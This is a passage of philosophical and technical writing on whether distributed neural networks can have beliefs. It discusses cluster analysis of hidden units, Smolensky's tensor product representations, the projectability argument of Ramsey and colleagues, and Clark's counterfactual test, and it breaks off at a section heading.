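In 2004 the philosopher Paul Skokowski argued that learning installs connections in a system, and that these connections carry content because of the circumstances in which the system learned. An animal does not consult this content when it reasons about what to do, but the structure that carries the content helps to cause the animal's behaviour, together with the beliefs and desires that are active at the time. Skokowski calls such states implicit beliefs.

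The requirement of learning matters because an account without it would include many more cases. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the female cricket, which finds a mate by turning towards his song. A tube in her body is built to transmit the song of her own species, so she does not need to store a description of it. Spitzer holds that anything that conveys information to a system is a representation of some sort, and suggests understanding such cases through tacit representations. Few people would say that the cricket believes anything about the song. Skokowski's account seems to exclude her tube, because evolution shaped it rather than her own learning.

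Backpropagation lets us trace part of the learning history of Network A's weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it leads from, so the weight stays the same if that unit is off. The eight weights reserved for dogs therefore changed only when the network was training on propositions about dogs, though the size of each change also depended on the other weights. Several propositions about dogs shaped these eight weights, and no weight was shaped by only one of the 16 propositions. If learning history identifies an implicit belief, Network A has no separate implicit belief for "Dogs have fur".

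Network B differs in that the eight weights used only for eggs changed only during training on "Fish have eggs". By Skokowski's standard, these weights are a fair candidate for an implicit belief with a structure of its own, though only because eggs have an unusual code.

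## Cluster analysis of hidden units as evidence for higher-level states

The argument from projectability relied on differences between the weights and biases of Networks A and B. But two networks with very different weights may sort their inputs into the same groups, which researchers can look for using cluster analysis. Andy Clark argued that these groups are real states at a higher level than the weights, and that common sense may be describing people at that level.

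### How to build a cluster tree

To analyse a trained network, a researcher keeps its weights fixed, presents every input again, and records the activation pattern each one produces in the hidden units. The researcher averages the patterns for inputs in the same category, measures the distance between every two averages, and joins the closest pair into a group. The researcher then measures the distances again, counting the new group as a single item, and joins the closest pair. Repeating this until only one group remains produces a tree in which categories with similar average patterns sit on neighbouring branches.

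Suppose a small network with two hidden units has learned to pronounce letters. The *a* in "bat" produces the pattern (0.9, 0.2) and the *a* in "cap" produces (0.7, 0.2), so the average for this pronunciation of *a* is (0.8, 0.2). The table gives such averages for four letters in this network and another.

| Letter | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| *a* as in "bat" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
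| *e* as in "bet" | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| *p* as in "pet" | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| *b* as in "bet" | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.7) |

The distance between two patterns is the straight-line distance. In the first network, the distance between *a* and *p* is √((0.8 − 0.2)² + (0.2 − 0.8)²), or about 0.85. The closest pair is *p* and *b*, at 0.1, so they join first. Under one common rule, the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. By this rule, *a* and *e* join next, at 0.2, and the two groups then join at 0.85. The tree has one branch for vowels and one for consonants, although the procedure used no information about which letters were vowels.

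The second network has a different pattern for every letter but exactly the same distances, and therefore the same tree. To turn the first network into the second, swap the two hidden units and reverse the sign of every weight and bias leading into the one that used to come first. Wherever that unit's activation was h, it is now 1 − h. The network's answers stay the same if the weight v from this unit to an output unit becomes −v and the output unit's bias c becomes c + v, because

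vh + c = −v(1 − h) + (c + v)

Network A's four hidden units have 24 possible orders, and each unit can be reversed or left as it is, which gives 16 combinations. The network therefore has up to 384 versions with different weights but the same answers and the same cluster tree. So different weights are poor evidence that two networks have nothing in common. But separately trained networks normally differ in more ways than this, and only experiments can show whether their trees are alike.

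### NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Text moves through a window seven letters wide, and the network gives the sound of the middle letter. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 in all. The network has 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, including biases. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the version they analysed on 1,000 common English words until it got 95 per cent of the sounds right.

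About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units were easy to interpret, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most helped encode several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg sorted the inputs into 79 categories, each pairing a letter with a sound, and averaged the hidden patterns in each category. Clustering these averages produced a tree that separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowel patterns grouped mainly by letter, while consonant patterns grouped more by similarity of sound.

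Sejnowski and Rosenberg applied the same procedure to three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, and nobody could match a hidden unit in one network with one that had the same function in another. Yet the cluster trees had the same hierarchy, with some differences in detail. They concluded that we should expect to find what such networks share "at the level of functional groupings of cells" rather than in single neurons or connections.

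The design of the output layer may explain some of this agreement. Most of the output units stood for features of how a speaker produces a sound, such as whether it is voiced, so the training examples already gave similar sounds similar codes. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* reports an analysis in which the code for sounds contained no such features. The hidden patterns still separated vowels from consonants, and they arranged the vowels by height and place of articulation (roughly, the position of the tongue). The network's mistakes fitted this arrangement, since the network tended to replace a vowel with a similar one. But the analysis also revealed that much of this structure is already present in the correspondences between English vowels and their spellings.

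Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, raised a related concern about Jeffrey Elman's networks, which learned to predict the next word in a text. Their hidden patterns clustered into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. But Steven Finch and Nick Chater had derived linguistically meaningful categories from the statistics of text without training a network of this kind. A cluster tree may therefore reflect the training data more than how a network works. This does little damage to Clark's argument, because people also learn from similar surroundings, which is presumably why so many of them share beliefs such as that dogs have fur. But it raises the question of what networks have in common when their training differs.

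### Clark's argument

In *Connectionist minds* (1995, first published in 1990), Clark used results like NETtalk's against the eliminativist argument. He argued that if networks with different weights share clusters, then the clusters are real higher-level states, and words like "belief" may refer to states at that level even though nothing among the weights corresponds to them.

Clark states the general principle in *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989): "good, higher level descriptions may group together physically heterogenous mechanisms". We can explain why a mechanical calculator and an electronic one both give 12 for 5 + 7 by saying that both add, although gears and circuits have little in common. In Clark's view, a vocabulary that groups systems in this way is legitimate if the grouping is interesting and useful, even if it doesn't pick out discrete states in the processing of any individual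 system. Clark also holds that such descriptions can be more than useful approximations, whereas Smolensky had treated conceptual descriptions as approximate.

Clark concludes that the conditional of Ramsey and colleagues is false. Even if a purely distributed network were a complete and accurate model of how each of us thinks, common sense could still be an accurate tool for a different kind of explanation. He also speculates that when people check and correct their own thinking, they may create symbols to stand for sets of distributed patterns. A mind that did this would not be purely distributed, so the conditional's antecedent would be false as well.

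The NETtalk trees are good evidence against one premise of the argument from projectability, that differently weighted networks share no suitable feature that connectionist theory can describe. A tree is such a feature because it depends only on distances between activation patterns. However, the three NETtalk networks had learned the same task, while Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with all the networks that store the information that dogs have fur, whatever else they store. Two people who both believe that dogs have fur may otherwise have learned very different things. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, reports Calvo Garzón's objection that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their patterns differently.

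### Measuring how much two networks share

Comparing trees by eye does not show how similar two networks are. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a numerical measure. They list the distance between every pair of hidden patterns in one network, list the distances between the patterns for the same pairs of inputs in another, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. With m inputs, each list contains m(m − 1)/2 distances. The two small networks in the worked example would have a correlation of 1.

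Laakso and Cottrell were answering Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that we could not tell whether two networks represent things in the same way unless we knew that the dimensions of their activation spaces had the same meanings. Comparing distances avoids this problem because it doesn't require interpreting any of the hidden units, and it works even when the networks have different numbers of them.

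Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples, each recorded as the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways: as decimals, as binary digits, as "Gaussian" bumps of activity over several units, and as serial numbers from 001 to 627. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. The networks learned to classify the samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple.

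| Codes compared | Correlation between inputs | Correlation between hidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks with the same code | identical inputs | above 0.87 |
| Decimal and Gaussian | nearly 1 | above 0.8 |
| Binary and either of these | about 0.6 | above 0.8 |
| Serial number and any other | almost none | somewhat lower |

The result for decimal and Gaussian codes is unsurprising, because the inputs were already arranged almost identically. The results for binary digits and serial numbers are more informative, since in those cases training made the networks more alike than their inputs were. (The serial numbers were not arbitrary. The samples came in order of colour, so a sample's number carried some information about its category.)

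The correlations are nevertheless weaker evidence than they seem. About one pair of samples in five has the same colour. Suppose that all samples of one colour produce the same hidden pattern, and that the distances between different colours have a standard deviation of a quarter of their average. If two networks placed the five colours in completely unrelated arrangements, the correlation between them would still be about

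(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25²) = 0.76

because both would have short distances within colours and long ones between them. Training required the networks to tell the five colours apart, so much of the similarity that Laakso and Cottrell measured may consist in their having done so.

Laakso and Cottrell also compared networks of different sizes. According to Shea, who describes a fuller version of the study published in 2000, networks with three to ten hidden units arranged the samples similarly. Shea also cites results by Dawson and colleagues suggesting that networks trained on the same task can arrange samples quite differently. Shared structure is therefore common enough to need explaining, but training on the same task does not guarantee it.

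Neuroscientists now compare brains with deep neural networks by a similar method, representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues note that such comparisons have produced contradictory findings, and show that incorrect inferences about mechanism could explain them. For example, one network might recognise camels by their shape and another by the sand behind them. If nearly every photograph of a camel shows sand, the two networks may arrange the photographs in much the same way while responding to different features. A high similarity score would then be poor evidence that the networks have the same beliefs about camels, or any at all.

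### Whether clusters have effects

In common-sense psychology, beliefs are causes, but it isn't obvious that clusters cause anything. An output unit responds to the current activation pattern. No part of the network measures the distances between patterns or groups them into a tree, so a critic can say that clusters are merely an analyst's summary of many separate patterns.

Shea replies that distance matters to what happens next in the network. If two hidden patterns h and k feed into the same output unit, the totals they produce there differ by

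v₁(h₁ − k₁) + v₂(h₂ − k₂) + …

which is small when the patterns are close together and the weights are moderate. Shea argues that this helps to explain how networks deal with inputs they were not trained on. A new input often falls into an existing cluster, and the next layer then treats it like the inputs already there. Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, makes the same point with a network that already represents cats, mice and elephants. If it encounters a hamster, the hamster's pattern is likely to be closest to the one for mice, and so to have similar effects.

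But patterns in the same cluster can have different effects if the weights are large. Suppose that an output unit in the first worked example has a weight of 0 from the first hidden unit, a weight of 20 from the second, and a bias of −6. Its total input is −2 for *a* and 2 for *e*, so its outputs are 0.12 and 0.88. Its output for *p* and *b* is almost 1. The output for *e* is therefore closer to the output for the consonants than to the output for *a*, although the tree groups the two vowels together. This is less of a problem in NETtalk, where almost all the weights were between −2 and 2, but small effects could still add up over 80 hidden units.

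Researchers therefore need to test whether a cluster matters to what a network does. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) hold that neural activity represents something only if later neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour, and point out that experimenters can test this by altering the activity. In NETtalk, one could move a hidden pattern from the vowel cluster to the consonant cluster and see whether the network then produced a consonant. The cluster analysis of NETtalk used recorded patterns and did not alter them. The network's confusion of similar vowels is indirect evidence that the clusters matter, but the inputs for those vowels might also have been similar.

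### From vowels to propositions

Although "vowel" names only a category, Shea holds that a cluster represents a whole proposition, roughly that the current sample is a vowel. On this account, a cluster represents the task-relevant property that its training samples share and that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters. If a new sample falls into the cluster but lacks that property, the network has misrepresented it.

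This answers part of Stich's (1994) complaint, in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, that Clark had not explained when a network misrepresents something or at what point in training it begins to represent anything. NETtalk's early training suggests that a network acquires its categories gradually. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on a child's speech, it soon distinguished vowels from consonants, but at first it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, so it sounded like babbling.

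Even so, the propositions that Shea finds in clusters concern only the sample the network is currently processing, and a cluster has no separate parts to represent the sample and its property. Shea accepts that the theory does not extend to conceptual thought. Henry can have a belief about his keys when he is nowhere near them, and nothing like the vowel cluster could represent that belief.

Network A seems more promising, because its inputs encode whole propositions about dogs, cats and fish. But a cluster in its hidden layer would contain the patterns for several propositions. If "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" fell into one cluster, the cluster might represent what they have in common, perhaps that both are true, but it would not be the belief that dogs have fur. That belief would have to correspond to a single point, at the tip of a branch. The three NETtalk trees agreed on the hierarchy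 but differed in details, so the evidence for shared structure may be weakest at the level of individual beliefs. Laakso and Cottrell's measure doesn't provide that evidence, because it compares whole arrangements of points and cannot match an item in one network with an item in another.

### Clusters and stored beliefs

Clusters are groups of activation patterns, which are too short-lived to be standing beliefs. As with single patterns, a defender can instead identify a standing belief with the network's disposition to enter the right cluster.

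A network can keep such a disposition while its patterns shift slightly, so it can lose one disposition and keep the rest more easily than if each required an exact pattern. This helps less with the Clouseau example. If a network concluded in a single pass that the butler was lying, without entering a cluster for the hotel belief or the train belief, we could not tell from the clusters which belief it had used.

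Clark later doubted that individual beliefs would correspond to regions of a network's activation space. *Dealing in Futures* considers a network with a region devoted to representing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. Clark says that such a region would be an inner item corresponding to the belief, but that it is unrealistic to expect single networks to have regions with such familiar contents. He thinks many specialised networks divide up the work of recognising people and everyday objects, and he cites as partial evidence the isolated and often curious deficits that brain damage can cause. On this view, saying that someone has a belief would describe the skills and responses of the whole person.

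On this view, a belief could exist even if no cluster in any network matched it, so the limits of cluster analysis are no longer a problem for common sense. But NETtalk's clusters also stop being evidence for it, because Clark does not identify beliefs with anything like a cluster. To say which belief Clouseau reasoned from, Clark has to rely on something else, such as what Clouseau would have concluded without that belief.

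## Tensor products and Smolensky's defence of belief

Someone can believe that dogs chase cats without believing that cats chase dogs, although both beliefs involve the same three concepts. NETtalk's clusters, which correspond to categories such as "vowel", cannot represent this difference because they have no separate parts for the chaser and the chased. Smolensky found a way for distributed activation patterns to represent it. He later defended belief against the argument from projectability.

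### A code for who chases whom

Adding two activation patterns is the simplest way to combine them, but the sum doesn't show which role each one plays. If the pattern for dogs is (2, 1) and the pattern for cats is (1, 3), the sum is (3, 4) for both "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Many early networks avoided this problem by giving each position its own group of units, as NETtalk does for the seven letters in its window. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compares these groups to the registers of a conventional computer and considers them unsuited to a connectionist model. He wanted a code in which every unit could help represent every part of a structure.

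His solution, tensor product representation, treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. Every filler and every role has a vector, which is a list of numbers such as an activation pattern. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these products:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

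Here the f's are the fillers, the r's are their roles, and ⊗ stands for this kind of multiplication.

For "Dogs chase cats", the role of chaser can have the vector (1, 1) and the role of chased the vector (1, −1). Binding dogs to the role of chaser gives (2 × 1, 2 × 1, 1 × 1, 1 × 1), or (2, 2, 1, 1). The table gives the other products and the sums.

| Sentence | Chaser | Chased | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
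| Dogs chase cats | dogs: (2, 2, 1, 1) | cats: (1, −1, 3, −3) | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| Cats chase dogs | cats: (1, 1, 3, 3) | dogs: (2, −2, 1, −1) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The two sentences now have different codes. To find the chaser in the first, we take its numbers in pairs, multiply each pair by the vector for chaser, and add. This gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2. The result, (4, 2), is twice the vector for dogs. If we use the vector for chased instead, we get (2, 6), which is twice the vector for cats.

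Smolensky proves that this method always recovers the right filler, apart from its overall size, if the role vectors are at right angles to each other, as they are here. Otherwise the result can also include parts of the other fillers. If the vector for chased were (1, 0), the code for "Dogs chase cats" would be (3, 2, 4, 1), and multiplying by the vector for chaser would give (5, 5), which is twice the vector for dogs plus the vector for cats. We can still recover the filler exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but we have to multiply by a specially calculated vector instead of the role's own. Here that vector is (0, 1), which gives (2, 1), the vector for dogs. With only two numbers in each role vector, no more than two roles can meet this condition, so a separate role for the verb would require longer role vectors.

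The code works less well for several sentences at once. Adding the codes for "Dogs chase cats" and "Foxes chase mice" gives the same total as adding the codes for "Foxes chase cats" and "Dogs chase mice". Smolensky describes this problem for pairs of letters and points out that more specific roles avoid it. For example, dogs could fill the role of chaser of cats. A tensor product account of belief needs some such remedy, since people have many beliefs about who does what. The codes are also activation patterns, so they could only be occurrent beliefs. A person's standing belief that dogs chase cats would still have to be stored somewhere in the weights.

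### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Smolensky began this work in response to a challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Someone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. Classical theories explain this by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different orders. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists must either leave systematicity unexplained or build networks that merely implement a classical system.

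Tensor products seemed to offer a third option, since they have structure but do not contain symbols as a sentence contains words. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued that this option fails because of that difference. They stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce an instance of it. Writing "Dogs chase cats" requires writing "dogs", but the code (3, 1, 4, −2) does not contain the vector (2, 1).

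Aydede (1997) says in *Language of Thought* that their main concern was causal. If the constituents are not actually present in the code, they cannot cause anything, so no process in the network can be sensitive to them. At best, the code would represent a sentence's structure without having that structure.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique set of components. For example, (3, 1, 4, −2) is also the sum of (3, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −2), which bind two entirely different fillers to the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). Guarini (1996) replies in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that "Jack loves Jill" could also be divided into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system divides it into words because someone built it to, and a tensor product network can likewise have connections that extract the right fillers.

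Guarini gives a similar reply about systematicity. Fodor and McLaughlin had observed that a connectionist could just as easily build a network that can represent aRb but not bRa. Guarini accepts this for connectionism in general, which he thinks has no defining features beyond massively parallel processing. But a tensor product architecture is more specific, and if it has the vectors for dogs, cats and the two roles, the procedure that produces one of the codes in the table can also produce the other.

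McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, notes that Smolensky's reply to the objection runs to 67 pages. The reply rests on a view that Smolensky also sets out in his work on grammar, that a mental representation is a distributed pattern of activity when analysed at a lower level and a symbolic structure when analysed at a higher level. On this view, *dogs* and *cats* are genuine parts of the representation at the higher level, and we should not expect to find them by looking through the list of activations.

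The example shows that a network can use the parts without first extracting them. Otherwise this view would be of little help. If we change the signs of the second and fourth numbers in (3, 1, 4, −2), we get (3, −1, 4, 2), the code for "Cats chase dogs". The same step exchanges chaser and chased whatever the two fillers are, because it turns each role vector into the other. It never produces the filler vectors, (2, 1) and (1, 3). So a process can respond systematically to structure without tokening the constituents.

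This is a very simple process, and human reasoning requires much more. Aydede says that Fodor and McLaughlin barely argue for their causal claim, beyond asking how else such a process could work. He also mentions that Chalmers claimed to have shown experimentally, using a network, that it can be done. But he thinks it was still unknown whether networks could handle structure this way well enough to explain thought.

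A critic might also object that the four activations cause everything the network does, leaving nothing for the vector for dogs to cause. The same objection would apply to a conventional computer, since its voltages cause everything it does, yet we still say that the computer responded to the word "dogs". Replacing dogs with foxes would change the result in both systems. The remaining difference is that the word has its own place in the computer's memory, while the vector has no separate place in the network. Fodor and McLaughlin need a reason to think that a cause must have a separate location, and Egan asked Ramsey and colleagues for the same thing.

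### What the dispute means for belief

Fodor and McLaughlin were defending a classical theory of thought, not arguing that there are no beliefs. Their objection concerns the parts of a representation, while Ramsey and colleagues required only that whole beliefs be discrete. Even if tensor product codes had no causally effective parts, a whole code could still have effects as a single state.

The replies to the objection are even less favourable to eliminativism. Aydede argues that a system has a language of thought if its representations have a syntax and its processes respond to that syntax, however that syntax is physically realised. Tensor product networks that met this condition would be language of thought models. If he is right, these networks are not rivals to symbolic models of the mind, and the 1990 argument does not apply to them.

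Guarini disagrees with Aydede and holds that a language of thought requires constituents in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. But he suggests that people could have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. Having a thought might consist in standing in a certain relation to a vector that expresses a proposition and has effects. A complete and precise account of a network's behaviour may be possible only at the level of single units, but he doubts it follows that the vector causes nothing.

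The dispute about systematicity had no clear winner. Robert Hadley observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct, probably no existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Robert Matthews calls the classical explanation "little more than a promissory note". He thinks Smolensky's explanation escapes the classicists' objections but fails for other reasons. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) still argued that Smolensky's solution did not work.

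For eliminativism, it matters more whether networks develop such codes without being designed to. Smolensky constructed his by hand, and in 1990 he doubted that a network could learn to represent linguistic structure with the learning rules of the time. Later research suggests that trained networks develop similar codes. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) used tensor products to approximate the internal codes of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. In experiments with digit sequences, it measured success by how often a network still gave the right output when the approximation replaced the network's own code.

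Some of these experiments used other ways of binding fillers to roles. Multiplying the two vectors element by element worked badly when each vector had 20 numbers, but about as well as the tensor product when each had 60. The results are therefore better evidence that the networks separate fillers from roles than that they combine them using the tensor product specifically.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that networks implicitly use transformed tensor products whenever they perform symbolic tasks. The transformation may stretch, rotate and shift the code until people can no longer see its structure, but a network can easily undo these changes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts a similar hypothesis for language models.

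A disguised code of this kind resembles the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues could not rule out, and this research provides some evidence that such a code is likely to exist. But the research concerns activation patterns, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were looking for separate propositions in what a network has stored.

### What networks that store the same proposition might share

According to the argument from projectability, the networks that store a given proposition share no projectable feature. Smolensky answered it in a chapter, *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief*. As the title indicates, he held that connectionist psychology has projectable predicates and that they support belief.

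In *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, Smolensky (1987) had allowed beliefs and goals only in approximate descriptions of a network. But a predicate can be projectable even if the description that uses it is approximate. Engineers still use the predicates of Newtonian mechanics to predict how things they have never tested will behave.

A very simple network shows what such a predicate could be. Suppose it has two input units, one output unit, and no hidden units or bias. The input for "Dogs have fur" is (1, 2), and the network answers "yes" if the total at its output unit is above zero. A network with weights w₁ and w₂ therefore stores this proposition if

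w₁ + 2w₂ > 0

One network might have the weights (3, −1) and another the weights (−3, 2). Each weight has the opposite sign in the other network, but the total w₁ + 2w₂ is 1 in both, so both output "yes". If we plot each possible pair of weights as a point on a plane, the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 divides the plane in two, and all the networks that output "yes" lie on the same side. With more weights, the space has more dimensions, but the boundary is still flat, and the region on one side of it is called a half-space. A stricter threshold, like the 0.9 that Ramsey and colleagues used, shifts the boundary but keeps it flat.

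The networks that store this proposition are all the networks that satisfy one inequality, however much their weights differ, so they are not a chaotic collection that we could specify only by listing their weights. The inequality also stays the same whatever else a network stores, which answers the worry about networks trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions. A network that stores the proposition that dogs have fur and fifteen others lies in sixteen half-spaces, and learning a seventeenth adds another inequality but does not change the first.

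The half-space also supports predictions that were not part of its definition. If two networks output "yes", a network with the average of their weights will too. Here the average is (0, 0.5), and the total is again 1.

We can also predict how learning one proposition affects the totals for others. When the network trains on "Dogs have fur", backpropagation adds some multiple k of (1, 2) to its weights. This raises the total for that proposition by 5k, raises the total for a proposition with the code (1, 1) by 3k, and leaves the total for one with the code (2, −1) unchanged. The size of k depends on the step size and the network's current error, but the proportions are the same for every network with these input codes. This generalisation is about the total, and whether the network answers "yes" depends on whether the total passes a threshold, much as being hot depends on temperature. A larger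 total also means that the weights would have to change more for the network to answer "no".

It might seem that such a network is too simple to matter, since no network without hidden units can learn the propositions in the 1990 example. But that is because the example places the codes for subject and predicate side by side in the input. A network can do without hidden units if its input is the tensor product of the two codes. For example, let the vector for both dogs and legs be (2, 1) and the vector for both fish and scales be (1, 2). A network with the weights (3, −3, −3, 3) then gives these totals:

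| Proposition | Input | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have legs | (4, 2, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Dogs have scales | (2, 4, 1, 2) | −3 |
| Fish have legs | (2, 1, 4, 2) | −3 |
| Fish have scales | (1, 2, 2, 4) | 3 |

All four answers are correct, and each depends on all four weights. Networks that store a proposition superpositionally can therefore share a simple feature. However, Ramsey and colleagues restricted their 1990 argument to networks with subsymbolic hidden units, so it does not apply to this network.

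### How hidden units complicate the region

In a network with hidden units, the weights into a hidden unit affect the answer only after the unit squeezes its total input, and the weights out of it then multiply the result. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is therefore no longer flat.

Suppose that a network has two hidden units, whose totals for "Dogs have fur" are 4 and −4. Their activations are about 0.98 and 0.02. If their weights to the output unit are 6 and −6 and the output unit's bias is −3, the output is 0.94, which counts as "true". A second network is the same but with the two hidden units swapped, so its output is also 0.94. If we average the two networks weight by weight, both hidden units have a total of 0, and both of their weights to the output unit are 0. Only the bias is left, so the output is 0.05, which counts as "false" even though the output of both original networks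 counts as "true".

We could avoid this result by matching the networks' hidden units before averaging. It would be reasonable to treat networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units as one network. But separately trained networks usually differ in other ways too, and matching may not remove those differences.

The generalisation about learning also becomes weaker. Without hidden units, training on one proposition changes the total for another by an amount that depends on how much their input codes overlap, which is the same in every network. With hidden units, the change also depends on the activations that the two propositions produce and on the weights to the output unit. Two networks that both accept "Dogs have fur" may therefore respond differently to training on "Cats have fur".

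Ramsey and colleagues were still wrong to suggest that we could specify the class only by listing the weights of each network in it. An activation pattern in Network A has to satisfy a single inequality to produce the answer "true", and we can calculate the pattern for "Dogs have fur" from the weights. Every network with this design that stores the proposition therefore satisfies that inequality. But a short definition does not make a predicate projectable, as "third son" shows. The question is whether the networks that satisfy the inequality have anything else in common.

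### A lawlike property or a redescription

One could object that the inequality adds nothing new, even for the simplest network. Its left-hand side is the total that the output unit would have if the network received "Dogs have fur" as input. Saying that the weights lie in the half-space therefore only restates that the network would answer "yes", whereas Ramsey and colleagues wanted a feature that explains the answer.

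The objection is partly right. The explanation it targets is like saying that a bridge held a ten-tonne lorry because it could carry ten tonnes. An engineer can explain more by showing how the bridge's capacity depends on the size and arrangement of its beams. Bridges with very different beams can have the same capacity, but the engineer's formula can be used to work out which changes would make any one of them collapse. Similarly, the inequality relates a network's answer to its weights, and can be used to work out which changes of weights would reverse that answer.

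Storing a proposition therefore seems to be a lawlike property of networks without hidden units, though a modest one. For Network A, the inequality is closer to a mere redescription. We can use it to calculate the answer of any network with that design, but knowing that one such network satisfies it helps us little in predicting how the others will learn or change. If these networks also arranged their hidden activations in similar ways, as some networks in the cluster studies did, they would have more in common and we could predict more about them.

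The inequality also depends on a particular input code. Networks A and B use the same code for dogs, but two people presumably do not have the same pattern of neural activity for dogs. We would have to say that each person's brain responds in the right way to whatever pattern encodes the proposition in that brain. This is not a serious problem for common sense, which groups believers by what their beliefs are about. But it means that the common feature depends partly on content and not on the weights alone, so a defender of belief also needs an account of what makes a pattern encode a proposition.

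Stich and Ted Warfield replied to both Smolensky and Clark in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* One theme of this reply appears in Stich's 1994 review of Clark's book. Stich complains that philosophers, himself included, had been trying to settle from the armchair what ordinary people think about beliefs. He adds, citing the reply, that he is "not at all convinced" that the existence of beliefs depends on what people think about them. This fits the doubts about reference he had expressed in 1991.

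If Stich is right about this, a successful argument from projectability would show at most that people are wrong to expect those who believe that dogs have fur to form a psychological kind, not that there are no beliefs. This concedes a lot to the defenders of belief, but it does not vindicate Smolensky, because it leaves open whether believers form such a kind if their minds are distributed networks.

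The strongest version of the argument infers that networks have nothing in common because their weights differ. This inference fails, since networks with very different weights can satisfy the same simple condition, and in the simplest networks this condition supports further predictions. A weaker version survives, because we cannot infer from these cases that networks with subsymbolic hidden units share a property that supports as many predictions as "believes that the train is late". That predicate lets us predict what people will say, what they will infer and whether they will hurry to the station. The networks in these examples do only one thing with a proposition, so they could not have such a property, whatever their weights were.

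A larger network might use the same proposition in many ways, and each use would have its own region of possible weights. If these regions were unrelated, a network could easily lie in one and not the others, and "believes that p" would be a poor guide to what it would do next. But if training that produced one use regularly produced the others, we could observe a few uses and predict the rest. This would make the predicate projectable in much the way that common sense supposes, and researchers could test for it in trained networks. Meng and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test when they edited a language model, and their results were mixed.

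Even a fully projectable predicate of this sort would not settle Clouseau's case. A network could be in both the region for the belief about the hotel and the region for the belief about the train. We could then say it had both beliefs, but not which of them had led it to conclude the butler was lying.

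## Whether one stored belief can act while another stays idle

We can know that Clouseau believes both that the train is out of service and that the hotel is closed without knowing which belief he reasoned from. Clark proposed to find out by asking what Clouseau would have concluded if he had lacked one of these beliefs. If this works, we can tell which belief he used without finding a separate state for either one in his memory.

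### Clark's counterfactual test

As Stich presents Clark's test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have taken it without that belief. Suppose you see a car crash and dial 999. You wouldn't have dialled if you hadn't believed there had been a crash, so that belief was a cause. You also believe that cats have fur, but you would have dialled without that belief, so it was idle. Clark thinks the test works even for a network whose storage is "inextricably mushy", because it concerns what the person would have done and not how the network is divided up.

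Stich objects that the test fails when a second cause would have had the same effect. Suppose that Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, which was more salient, while his belief about the hotel was idle. Without the train belief, he might well have recalled that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. He would then not have needed the train belief to reach that conclusion, even though it was the belief he reasoned from. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion, or several reasons for the same action.

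This objection is serious because the eliminativist argument relies on cases of this kind. Clark's test works well for the crash and the cats, but Alice and Clouseau each have a second reason that could have replaced the first.

Clark later became less committed to the view that beliefs are causes. Stich reports in his review of Clark's book that by 1994 Clark denied that common sense must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark suggests that perhaps only a whole organism in its surroundings carries the content of a belief. If so, Clouseau as a whole carries both of his beliefs, and we can't distinguish their effects by finding a different carrier for each.

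To keep this view from counting every well-behaved robot as a believer, Clark required believers to have a conscious mental life and to be able to judge that they have misapplied a concept. Stich was fairly sure that his cat could not make such a judgment. These conditions don't help determine which belief Clouseau reasoned from, since he satisfies them either way.

### Holding the backup fixed

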